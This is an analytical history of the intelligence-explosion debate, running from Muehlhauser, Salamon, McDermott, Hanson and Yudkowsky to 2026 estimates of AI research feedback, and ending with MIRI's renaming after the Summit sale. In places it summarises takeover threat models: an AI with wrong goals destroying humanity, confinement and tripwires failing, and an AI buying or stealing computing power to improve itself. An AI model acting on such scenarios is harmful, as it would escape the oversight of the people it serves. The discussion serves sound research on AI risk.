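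None of this establishes how much each round of improvement would gain, which Yudkowsky addressed in the Institute's 2013 report. Muehlhauser and Salamon leave open how fast the takeoff would be, whether it would happen in one place, and whether it would produce one dominant machine or several. They make a good case that human-level AI would not stay at the human level for long, because copying and faster hardware alone would be enough to take it further, but their case for a "rapid cascade" is much weaker.

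### McDermott's theorem

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had tried to show that such a loop could not continue. He disputed a premise of the 2010 paper by Chalmers, who expected an explosion if people built AI by an "extendible method", meaning one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that no such methods exist unless P = NP.

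P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ and that no fast general method exists for the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete. McDermott's formal version of an extendible method requires each new program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size growing at each step.

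This might matter for the same reason as Vinge's imagined "Murphy's Counterpoint". If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, the size of problem a machine can handle grows only with the logarithm of its speed. If intelligence consisted of solving such problems exactly, enormous improvements in machines would bring very small gains in intelligence.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon accept that P and NP are probably different but deny that an explosion needs McDermott's kind of method. They say it needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The reply is convincing on this point, because people do not solve large NP-complete problems exactly either, and a machine could beat them with better approximations. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with the reply, but acknowledged that it didn't answer everything in McDermott's paper. McDermott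 had also complained that Chalmers did not show that any existing method was extendible *enough*, and the theorem's failure does not settle that.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a faulty draft of McDermott's *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) because of a misunderstanding with the editors. A footnote directs readers to a corrected version.

### Harm, benefit and Hanson's objection

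The last claim depends on separating intelligence from goals. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" defines intelligence so that an extremely intelligent agent can want anything, and a more intelligent agent is better at getting what it wants. An AI that does not specifically value people might destroy them while collecting resources for something else. According to the abstract, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" do this. The paper later calls human extinction the "default outcome" of advanced AI. Besides the argument from convergent goals, this stronger claim assumes that the AI becomes powerful enough to succeed and that its makers fail to give it acceptable goals.

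"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" gives reasons to expect that attempts to make AI safe will fail. A brain emulation, or an AI produced by simulated evolution, may have no clear place where a programmer could enter its goals. Even if it did, someone would have to describe what humans value, which is complicated. Confining the AI or fitting it with tripwires would require people to outwit something much more intelligent than they are. An AI that only answers questions might be safer, but it would just delay the problem until another team built an AI less carefully. The paper recommends that work on safety advance faster than work on capability, a policy it calls "differential intellectual progress".

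"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" gives less argument for the benefits it promises. It says that curing cancer and achieving economic stability are ultimately problems of being smart enough to work out how. This is plausible for cancer, though even a brilliant researcher has to wait for trial results. It is less plausible for economic stability, where people often know of a remedy but disagree about who should pay for it.

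In a comment printed after the chapter, Hanson argues that none of these worries has much to do with AI. Human capacity has grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster along with it, so older generations share more of their lives with younger ones who are more powerful and have different values. He quotes the chapter's description of superior machines, replacing "machines" with "descendants", to show that the complaint would be the same. In his view, parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, and the authors want complete success.

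He calls their solution "value totalitarianism". It would need every team building AI to agree on good values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. He doubts this is feasible and is wary of the power it would require, but he grants that it is one of the responses to consider.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" had already answered a similar point that Hanson made against Chalmers, replying that earlier conflicts between generations did not threaten the whole human species. That difference matters if the paper is right about extinction, but Hanson could say that the reply assumes what it needs to show. Much depends on how far the machines' values would be from ours. Human children inherit brains like their parents' and grow up among people, whereas a designed AI might do neither. A brain emulation would at least have a humanlike brain, so Hanson's comparison fits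 it better.

Hanson also relies on the historical acceleration that Muehlhauser and Salamon took care not to assume. If change levels off, as Modis expects, the conflict between generations that Hanson describes should ease, but a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous. Hanson's argument about power is stronger. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could "permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs", which is very close to what he fears, and they say little about who would decide what it should value.

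### What changed between the drafts and the book

Muehlhauser worked on the argument in public. He already preferred Good's phrase in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*, which he posted in November 2011 under his LessWrong username (lukeprog 2011). A reader objected to his using "explosion" without "an" or "the", but the book still refers to "the possibility of intelligence explosion". According to a note introducing *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, one aim of the opening pages was to show readers that the authors took seriously "some common concerns about singularity thinking".

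A later draft still listed three meanings of "technological singularity", much as Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had. One reader thought the essay was the obvious source to cite but wondered whether its typology had appeared in any academic publication. The printed chapter leaves out the three meanings and cites Sandberg's overview. The authors also revised the draft's statement that arguments about machine consciousness "are not objections to the singularity", so that it refers to AI and the possibility of an intelligence explosion instead.

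One revision moved back toward the older term. The draft's opening lines used only "intelligence explosion", but the printed version adds "technological singularity" as a synonym, perhaps because a reader had complained that "the singularity" appeared later in the draft without a definition. The synonym also matched Chalmers's usage. In the footnote answering Hanson, the paper uses "the singularity" as its own term. Muehlhauser and Salamon were therefore more concerned with avoiding Kurzweil's premises than with avoiding the word.

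The disclaimers worked less well for readers who had never heard of Kurzweil and so did not need to be told that the argument wasn't his. The newcomer who read the draft thought they made the paper sound defensive, and did not know what it meant to refrain from assuming Moore's law.

One reader of the draft found it "painful" to see Good's phrase used only for the future. This reader thought that intelligence had been exploding for thousands of years through culture and technology, and that a nuclear explosion begins when the material reaches critical mass, not when the casing breaks. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" had defined the term as something that starts from human-level AI, which could answer the objection. But the complaint shows that the meaning of "intelligence explosion" could also drift towards accelerating change once people argued about when it started.

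The book mixes the old and new vocabulary. Its table of contents gives Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter the old title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", so the version with "Intelligence Explosion" in its title is probably the Institute's own copy. That makes it weaker evidence that the Institute changed its academic vocabulary first. The book is dated 2012 but lists Muehlhauser and Salamon as members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the Institute took only in January 2013. The e-mail address beneath that name ends in singularity.org.

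## The 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics"

Muehlhauser and Salamon had left open how much a machine would gain from each round of improving itself. Yudkowsky took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written for MIRI, as the Institute now called itself. On the first page he warns readers not to confuse the intelligence explosion with a general economic or technological speedup, which is "now often termed a 'Singularity'". Six years earlier he had counted the intelligence explosion as a school of "Singularity thought". Here he treats "Singularity" as a name for the speedup instead, though not quite consistently, since he later says the term sometimes includes the intelligence explosion.

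His example of a mere speedup is Hanson's 1998 model of an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. Anyone who buys a computer can add a skilled worker by running another copy on it. The supply of labour, which normally grows slowly, then grows as fast as people can build computers. Hanson concludes that the world economy would double in months, compared with about fifteen years when he wrote. But the ems are no more intelligent than the people they copy, and the model does not cover what happens when a mind designs a better one.

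Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Minds use thought to make minds larger, faster or better designed, and the return is the resulting gain in the amount and quality of thought. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers had identified the key assumption as a "proportionality thesis": if a system's intelligence increases by δ, the intelligence of the systems it can design also increases by δ.

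Suppose a machine scoring 100 on some scale can design one that scores 110. If the thesis holds, the new machine is ten points better as a designer, so it can design one that scores 120, which can design one that scores 130, and so on. But if each extra point in the designer adds only half a point to the design, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and never pass 120. There is no explosion in this second series, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would.

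Yudkowsky invented the definition of intelligence that the 2012 survey uses, but he says it may not suit this question. He instead uses "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", because a machine able to invent powerful technologies would matter whatever we called it. An AI that earns money to rent more computers therefore counts as reinvesting.

### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky introduces the mathematics with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. The chain-reaction comparison in his 2007 essay relies on the same factor, and the threshold for growth is again 1. Adding bricks raises k because a neutron then has more chances to hit uranium before it escapes.

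The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. As his team added layer 57, they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they drew a rod out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod drawn out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

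At that point k was 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds, so the average round lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons were far quicker, but about 0.6 per cent came later, from the breakdown of the fragments of split atoms, and these delayed neutrons slowed the whole process. The "prompt" neutrons, which come directly from the splitting, had a k of only 0.9946 and could not have kept the reaction going alone. If prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took twenty-eight minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

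The length of each round matters for an AI too, since rewriting code is much quicker than building a new chip factory. Yudkowsky says an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is much worse than one that returns 0.1 per cent an hour. With returns reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

In a footnote he says that "no argument by analogy is intended". Uranium atoms are not intelligent, and he uses the pile only as a simple process to start with. He also points out that a rational agent tries to get round whatever is holding it back, whereas the bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out. He therefore thinks the problem belongs with economics, and takes "microeconomics" in his title from the study of agents who try to get the best return on their investments.

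Fermi could pull the rod out safely because he understood neutrons and uranium. Someone without that understanding who piled up bricks and watched the graph would have had no warning before the growth became uncontrollable. Yudkowsky says we have no comparable understanding of minds, so he hopes only to learn whether k would be below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

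In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for this scenario, much like Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", is that returns rise only with the logarithm of the work, because most problems have exponentially many possible solutions to search. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gains log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on.

If w = 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first gain is 6.908. With 1,006.908 units to invest, the AI gains 6.915, and the next round changes that figure by less than 0.00001. The gain settles near 6.91, so all the reinvestment adds about 0.1 per cent. In Yudkowsky's story of such a world, engineers build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve little more than one. Human workers remain cheaper, and Moore's law ends because faster chips are hardly worth buying.

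This result depends on counting the gain in the same units as the work. If each unit of gain instead multiplied the AI's capacity for work by about 2.7, a gain of 6.9 units would multiply it a thousandfold, and the process would not fizzle. So we can't predict whether the process will fizzle just from knowing that returns are logarithmic. We also need to know how much work the AI can do with what it gains.

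In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed this. The world is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and its economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, it makes no difference if some of the agents run on silicon. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of all progress in computer science, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the world's thinking, which gives people some time to react.

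An "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k well above 1. In a nuclear bomb k is about 2.3, which engineers consider enormous. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. It then learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by e-mail and uses them to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of the folding problem without general intelligence, and no such machinery followed. Predicting how proteins fold was therefore a poor sign of what would come next, though the argument about k does not depend on it.

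### Evidence from chess and human evolution

Yudkowsky lists a dozen conflicting growth records that might help to choose between these cases. When a chess program gets exponentially more computing power, it looks ahead a steadily increasing number of moves and its rating rises steadily, much as the fizzle argument predicts. But chess also shows that better software can achieve more with less hardware, as the 2012 survey had pointed out. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent of the points against them. The later rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is too large to be explained by how the ratings were calculated. However, people wrote the better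 programs, so the record shows that better algorithms existed but not whether a machine could have found them.

Intel's research spending grew exponentially, and the power of its chips grew even faster. Scientists also publish exponentially more papers, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law of growth covers these cases, and that we cannot choose a law for AI by picking the case that most resembles it.

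His own case for high returns starts from human evolution. By his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to go from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to go from *Homo erectus* to us. If each advance in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second interval should have been far longer. The argument works only if the two advances were of similar size, and he admits judging their size loosely from skulls, throats and tools.

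His argument from energy is better. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with slightly less. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, just as somebody whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting when bulbs improve. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The benefits of more thinking must therefore have continued to outweigh the energy it used.

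The mathematics of natural selection also limits how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations. A mutation with a tenth of that advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes nearly 7,700. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

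However, a very small gain in intelligence can bring a large reproductive benefit if everyone wants to mate with the cleverest person available. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his argument to some degree.

He also considers the objection that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because we can talk and write. On this view, language let knowledge accumulate, but a species can acquire it only once, so we shouldn't expect a better brain to produce another advantage as large. He replies that we may be only slightly past the threshold. People can't copy a skill directly from one head to another, as AIs might, and it would be surprising if such a young species had already passed every important threshold. This is a reason to expect some further gains, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

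Yudkowsky extends the argument from evolution to an AI that designs its own improvements. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, intelligence increased at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. By the same reasoning, if an AI gets better at improving itself as it becomes more intelligent, its intelligence should increase faster and faster.

However, a straight line supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wants. If steady effort produces steady gains, and effort is proportional to intelligence, then intelligence grows exponentially. The doublings get shorter only if the original line curved upward. He thinks it may have, but that stronger selection for brains could explain the curve. His evidence therefore puts human evolution close to the boundary between steady and accelerating growth. Exponential growth could still be alarmingly fast if an AI completed each round of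 self-improvement in minutes.

Some rounds would take longer because the AI would have to wait for experiments. Faster physicists would still need somebody to build a particle accelerator, and faster astronomers would still queue for telescopes. Yudkowsky compares such waits to delayed neutrons. He argues that they do not dominate most research, since most laboratories close at night and would have reason to stay open if equipment were the bottleneck. But his evidence comes from laboratories with human researchers, and if thinking became a million times faster, many laboratories would have to wait for their equipment too.

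### The dispute with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated this in 2008, and much of the 2013 report continues the argument. Hanson first objected to the method. People who plan a project in detail tend to be too optimistic, and they forecast better by asking how long similar projects took. He applied this "outside view" to the singularity. Animal brains, humans, farming and industry each began a period of faster growth, with little warning. He estimated from past figures that after another such change, the economy would end up doubling every week to month. He also thought it was far too easy to invent new concepts for the distant future, and wanted them tested on familiar cases first.

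Yudkowsky answers with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the Federal Reserve tried to use this in the 1970s, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship changed. Moore's law, too, lasts only as long as the behaviour that produces it, which is the work of human engineers thinking at human speed. It would be strange if engineers who thought a million times faster still took eighteen months to double the power of a chip.

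Yudkowsky had raised this with Kurzweil in person in 2001, asking why his chart continued Moore's law unchanged to the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky disagreed, for the reason he gave in the 2007 essay, but added that Kurzweil had answered on the spot and might have changed his mind since.

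By 2013, Moore's law mattered less to Yudkowsky's view than it had when he devised his series of shortening doublings. He now expected an AI to gain mostly from better algorithms, and to rent existing machines before waiting for new chips. This put him even further from Kurzweil than the 2007 essay suggests.

Yudkowsky also complains that everyone who takes the outside view chooses a different comparison. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses farming and industry, and an online critic used failed prophecies of a new world. This is a good objection to Hanson's precise doubling times. But Yudkowsky concedes that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, and he had not yet built one that anybody could test. So Hanson's caution about untested concepts was reasonable in 2013.

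Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to invest in. In Hanson's model, growth comes from adding more minds. Yudkowsky expects more growth from larger or faster minds, and the most from better-designed ones, because no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that he doesn't consider a factor negligible just because his model omits it, since every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that leaving out these particular factors must make the forecast too low. That seems right if the factors are available soon. Hanson's model remains useful for a period in which people can copy minds but not improve them.

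Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess match between Kasparov and "The World" as evidence that the number of thinkers is a poor substitute for their quality. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. According to a footnote added later, Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions. They could not read his thoughts, so the match is weak evidence about how well groups think.

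The most consequential dispute is over whether one AI could pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson expects AIs to share and sell their improvements, as countries now do. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3 per cent, partly because China could import knowledge that others had produced. Yudkowsky compares AI with human evolution, in which chimpanzees fell further behind because they could not borrow our genes. He thinks AI projects may keep their improvements secret, and may be too different to use each other's.

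How much a lead matters depends on the rate of growth. A one-week lead puts a project less than 0.1 per cent ahead if capability doubles every fifteen years, but makes it 128 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every day. High returns could therefore produce a single winner even if knowledge spread fairly quickly. Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner, but Hanson had shifted his view a little. The fast progress of chess programs after their developers began sharing code persuaded him that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

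### What the report leaves unsolved

Yudkowsky does not calculate k for any AI. He proposes that researchers first write down each side's assumptions as growth curves and say which historical records would refute them. They could then put the rival curves into one framework and eventually work out how probable each outcome is. He doubts this would settle much soon, and expects the first attempts to end in "Dunno".

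One open question is how capable an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion. Good assumed a machine far better than any human at everything. Yudkowsky considers this much more than necessary, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight and an AI would only need to be good at designing AI. He guesses that the threshold lies well above a program that merely speeds up other programs and well below a fast-thinking von Neumann with many copies, which leaves a very wide range. Another question is how fast AI would improve near the human level, because this determines whether people would have time to react. He does not expect any model to predict when AI will arrive, and his best guess differed from that of the researcher Carl Shulman by forty-five years.

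Yudkowsky says openly that he already believes the answer is an explosion, and that he would probably expect to find a mistake in any model that gave a different result. The report's question is more valuable than his answer, because someone who doesn't expect an explosion can use the same framework.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Nine economists have since tried to measure something very close to k. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or computers. Some of the nine work at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. METR (2026) explains in a July research note that it wants to know whether capabilities will improve faster than they already do.

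Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, counting the work AI does as effort. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth gradually slows unless people add other inputs. They do not use the letter k, but their product works in the same way, giving the further improvement, in per cent, that follows from an initial improvement of 1 per cent.

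They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent, so each full point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

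The second quantity is harder to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

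Their figures give a product of about 0.56. It is sensitive to the first quantity, for which they list several estimates. The table varies the yearly improvement in algorithms and keeps their other assumptions. The last column uses a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain per point needed to sustain acceleration | Product if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Product if AI makes them twice as productive |
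|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Combining the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with Anthropic's figure would therefore reverse the conclusion, but there are good reasons not to combine them. Engineers' reports probably exaggerate the gain, and engineering is only part of research, which also needs computers for experiments. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would reduce the first quantity. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The negative conclusion is more plausible, but it rests on very rough numbers.

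An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity rose by a third over the first eight points and then tripled over the next eight, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the product for the later period would be about 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

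Even if the product is above 1, it might not stay there. Suppose a system spends half its computing on each of two processes and AI can improve only one. However good that process becomes, the whole system can at most double in efficiency. AI might also use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, after several researchers had remarked that agents reach only the low-hanging fruit.

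METR has tried to measure such work directly, in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, it estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with a computing budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already improved many times, which made the test hard. METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

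Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and answer that it might not if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Their models also include the money that more capable AI earns, which Yudkowsky mostly set aside. That money pays for more computers and data, which produce more capable AI. This can strengthen the feedback, though more slowly than a change to software. Progress can be fast even if the product is below 1, since companies are still adding computers and staff. To replace the guesswork about the second quantity, they want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and to run trials measuring how much more research people do with a better model.

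## The sale of the Singularity Summit and the new name

On 6 December 2012 the Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded and where he was still chancellor. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to stop calling itself the Singularity Institute, which is why Yudkowsky's report carries the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute had not yet chosen that name at the time.

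### What Singularity University bought

Muehlhauser told supporters in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) that the university had first approached the Institute about the Summit in late 2011, and that the deal had taken a year to close. He credited his predecessor, Michael Vassar, with building a conference that someone wanted to buy, and compared the sale to "a successful exit", start-up founders' term for selling their company.

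Singularity University (2012) announced in a press release that it had acquired the Summit and would also acquire "the Singularity Institute brand, including the singularity.org domain". The Institute would continue "under a new brand to be determined" and help produce the Summit in some later years. The university planned to expand the conference to cover the eight subjects it taught. One of these was AI and robotics, and the others included energy, medicine and design.

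Other accounts describe the purchase differently. On the same day, 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the university had bought "the rights to the name Singularity Institute". It added that the university had taken over the popular website Singularity Hub only days before and seemed to be merging the Singularity brands. Joshua Fox, who wrote *The Singularity Wars*, thought the university had bought "the entire 'Singularity' brand". In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had sold the conference and would change its name "to reduce brand confusion", but did not mention selling the old name.

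The best evidence is the press release, which comes from the buyer and quotes Muehlhauser, so the Institute had presumably seen it. 33rd Square mostly repeated it. On this evidence, the university bought the conference, the Institute's old name and the singularity.org domain. Fox's description is too broad, because the university already had "Singularity" in its own name and nobody could sell a word that philosophers and novelists also used. Neither side seems to have published the contract, so it is unclear whether the Institute accepted any limits on using the word elsewhere.

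The Institute had only moved to singularity.org earlier in 2012, after buying the address from someone who used it to list relevant organisations. On the day of the sale, the Institute appealed to donors in a post that is now MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012). It listed the redesigned Singularity.org among the year's accomplishments, then announced that it would launch a new website because of the sale.

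The university had already asked about the Summit when the Institute moved to singularity.org. The Institute probably did not yet expect to sell its name, since in June it was still telling supporters that a name change within a year was very unlikely. It is also possible, though less likely, that the Institute thought a better address would make its brand worth more.

### Where the money went

Neither side announced a price. Muehlhauser called it "a sizable chunk of funding", and the Institute told donors three times that winter that most of the money would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. It had reason to repeat this, because it was in the middle of a fundraising drive and people who heard about the sale might have assumed it no longer needed their donations. The drive still succeeded. Supporters gave $115,000 by 20 January, which a group of larger donors matched.

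Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a profile compiled from the organisation's tax filings, gives yearly totals.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 | $430,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $752,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $1,778,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 | $2,186,000 |

We cannot work out the price from these figures, because they don't separate the sale from donations. Revenue held up in 2013 even though the organisation no longer sold Summit tickets. The university's payment or a large gift may explain this.

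The Institute's spending fell by almost half in 2013, when it no longer had a conference to run or a rationality programme to support. It saved about a million dollars that year, which is consistent with its plan to set money aside for researchers it had not yet hired. It had also promised to spend a much larger share of its income on research, but the totals don't show whether it did.

### How the Institute chose its name

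In a blog post on 30 January 2013, MIRI announced its new name and explained that it had agreed to the change when it sold the Summit, "to avoid brand confusion between the Singularity Institute and Singularity University". It gave other reasons for choosing the new name.

MIRI reported that, according to what it called market research, researchers in particular might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI accepted that its new name did not describe its work in detail, and called this "a feature, not a bug". It pointed out that universities and independent research organisations often use general names, and gave five examples, including the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute.

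The Institute did not publish how many people it had asked, which names it had tested or how the alternatives scored, so outsiders cannot check the research. Still, the advice was sensible, because a general name would survive another change of plans. The Institute's full name had already outlasted the founders' plan to build an AI as soon as possible.

The researchers' worry about partisanship is also understandable. None of MIRI's five examples has a name that commits its staff to a thesis. A mathematician at a "Center for Intelligent Systems" can believe anything about the future of those systems, but at an imaginary "Intelligence Explosion Institute" they would have to defend or disown Good's argument whenever a colleague asked where they worked.

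MIRI also thought its new name was easy to spell and pronounce, and that it reflected a shift "toward more technical research". The Institute had begun to describe this shift in December, when it told supporters that it had concentrated for twelve years on building a movement through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. It said it now had enough supporters to find researchers among them, and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

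The institute had already tried the new kind of work in November 2012, when Yudkowsky and three others spent a week in Berkeley on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The participants estimated that their results were worth one to three papers. MIRI later explained that they had found a way to use probabilities to let a system of logic describe its own truths without running into some of the classical paradoxes of self-reference. Such results might eventually help with Yudkowsky's question of how a mind could safely modify itself. MIRI arranged a second, three-week workshop for April 2013.

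Several people who had worked on the Institute's public activities left around this time. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved to Michigan. Anissimov left in January because of the sale and what MIRI's *March Newsletter* called "major changes" to its communications strategy. The Center for Applied Rationality, which the Institute had set up to teach better reasoning, became a separate charity, and Anna Salamon left to run it.

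MIRI had been unable to get miri.org and expected to open its new website at intelligence.org before 5 March. By the time it sent its March newsletter, the site was running and the staff's old e-mail addresses at singinst.org and singularity.org had stopped working. When MIRI welcomed visitors to the site, it said the design reflected the move from "movement-building" to technical research. It kept an archive of the 2006 to 2012 Summit talks there.

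MIRI states on its *Transparency and Financials* page that it was known as the Singularity Institute until February 2013. This may be an approximate date for the whole changeover, or the date when the new name became official for tax purposes.

The donation appeal of 6 December is among the old pages that now carry the new name, though the phrase "SI staff members" remains. A subscriber forwarded the Singularity Institute's original December newsletter to several online groups on 18 December, and that copy keeps the old name in its opening, "Dear friends of the Singularity Institute".

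### What supporters thought

Many supporters liked the new name. One had found the old name clunky, with two parts that did not fit together, and had typed the wrong web address for half a year. Another thought "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. A third joked that an accurate version of the old name would have said "for or against Artificial Intelligence", depending on which seemed wiser at the time.

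One reader disliked the change but suspected that this was nostalgia. Someone suggested imagining that the Institute had always been called MIRI, then asking whether renaming it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence would seem like an improvement. They admitted that this test ignores the value of keeping the same name. The test is still useful, because few people in 2013 would have chosen the older name for a new group of mathematicians.

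Another commenter pointed out that "Miri" was the title of a *Star Trek* episode in which a catastrophe has killed most of a planet's population, and the surviving children refuse to believe that they are in danger too. Someone, apparently a staff member, replied that nobody at the institute had known the plot.

Fox thought the organisation had "ditch[ed] two taboo words at once". The second was "artificial intelligence", which in his experience had been unusable in the software industry since the early 1990s, when the field failed to meet expectations and lost its funding. He had worked for a software company whose staff avoided the phrase even among themselves, although one of the founders had a degree in AI. The Institute does not seem to have shared his concern. It did not mention a taboo when it explained the new name, and two of the five institutions it cited as models had AI in their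 names.

Fox also worried that the new name was too broad, since any group working on AI could use it. A stranger might even think that MIRI was trying to build intelligent machines quickly, when it was mainly worried about what would happen if somebody did. The new name risked suggesting nothing in particular, but for an organisation that wanted to hire mathematicians, that was probably better than the old name, which had made people think of Kurzweil.

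Some supporters asked about the motives for the new name. One thought the Institute was trying to escape the negative image of its old name. Another saw the agreement with Singularity University as evidence of a different motive, but doubted that confusion between the two organisations was really a problem. Someone replied that people mixed them up "all the time", and a commenter who had evidently dealt with the press for the Institute said that nearly every journalist did so.

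A friend of one supporter claimed to know many people at "SingInst", then named only strangers. Somebody from the Institute told a businessman that the university had bought the Summit from them, and he wrote back to offer the Institute his product "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit". He had just been told the difference between the two organizations, so better explanations would probably not have solved the problem.

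The university's press release could have confused readers about who founded the Summit. Its opening sentence credited the Institute with founding it in 2006, but a later paragraph named Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders.

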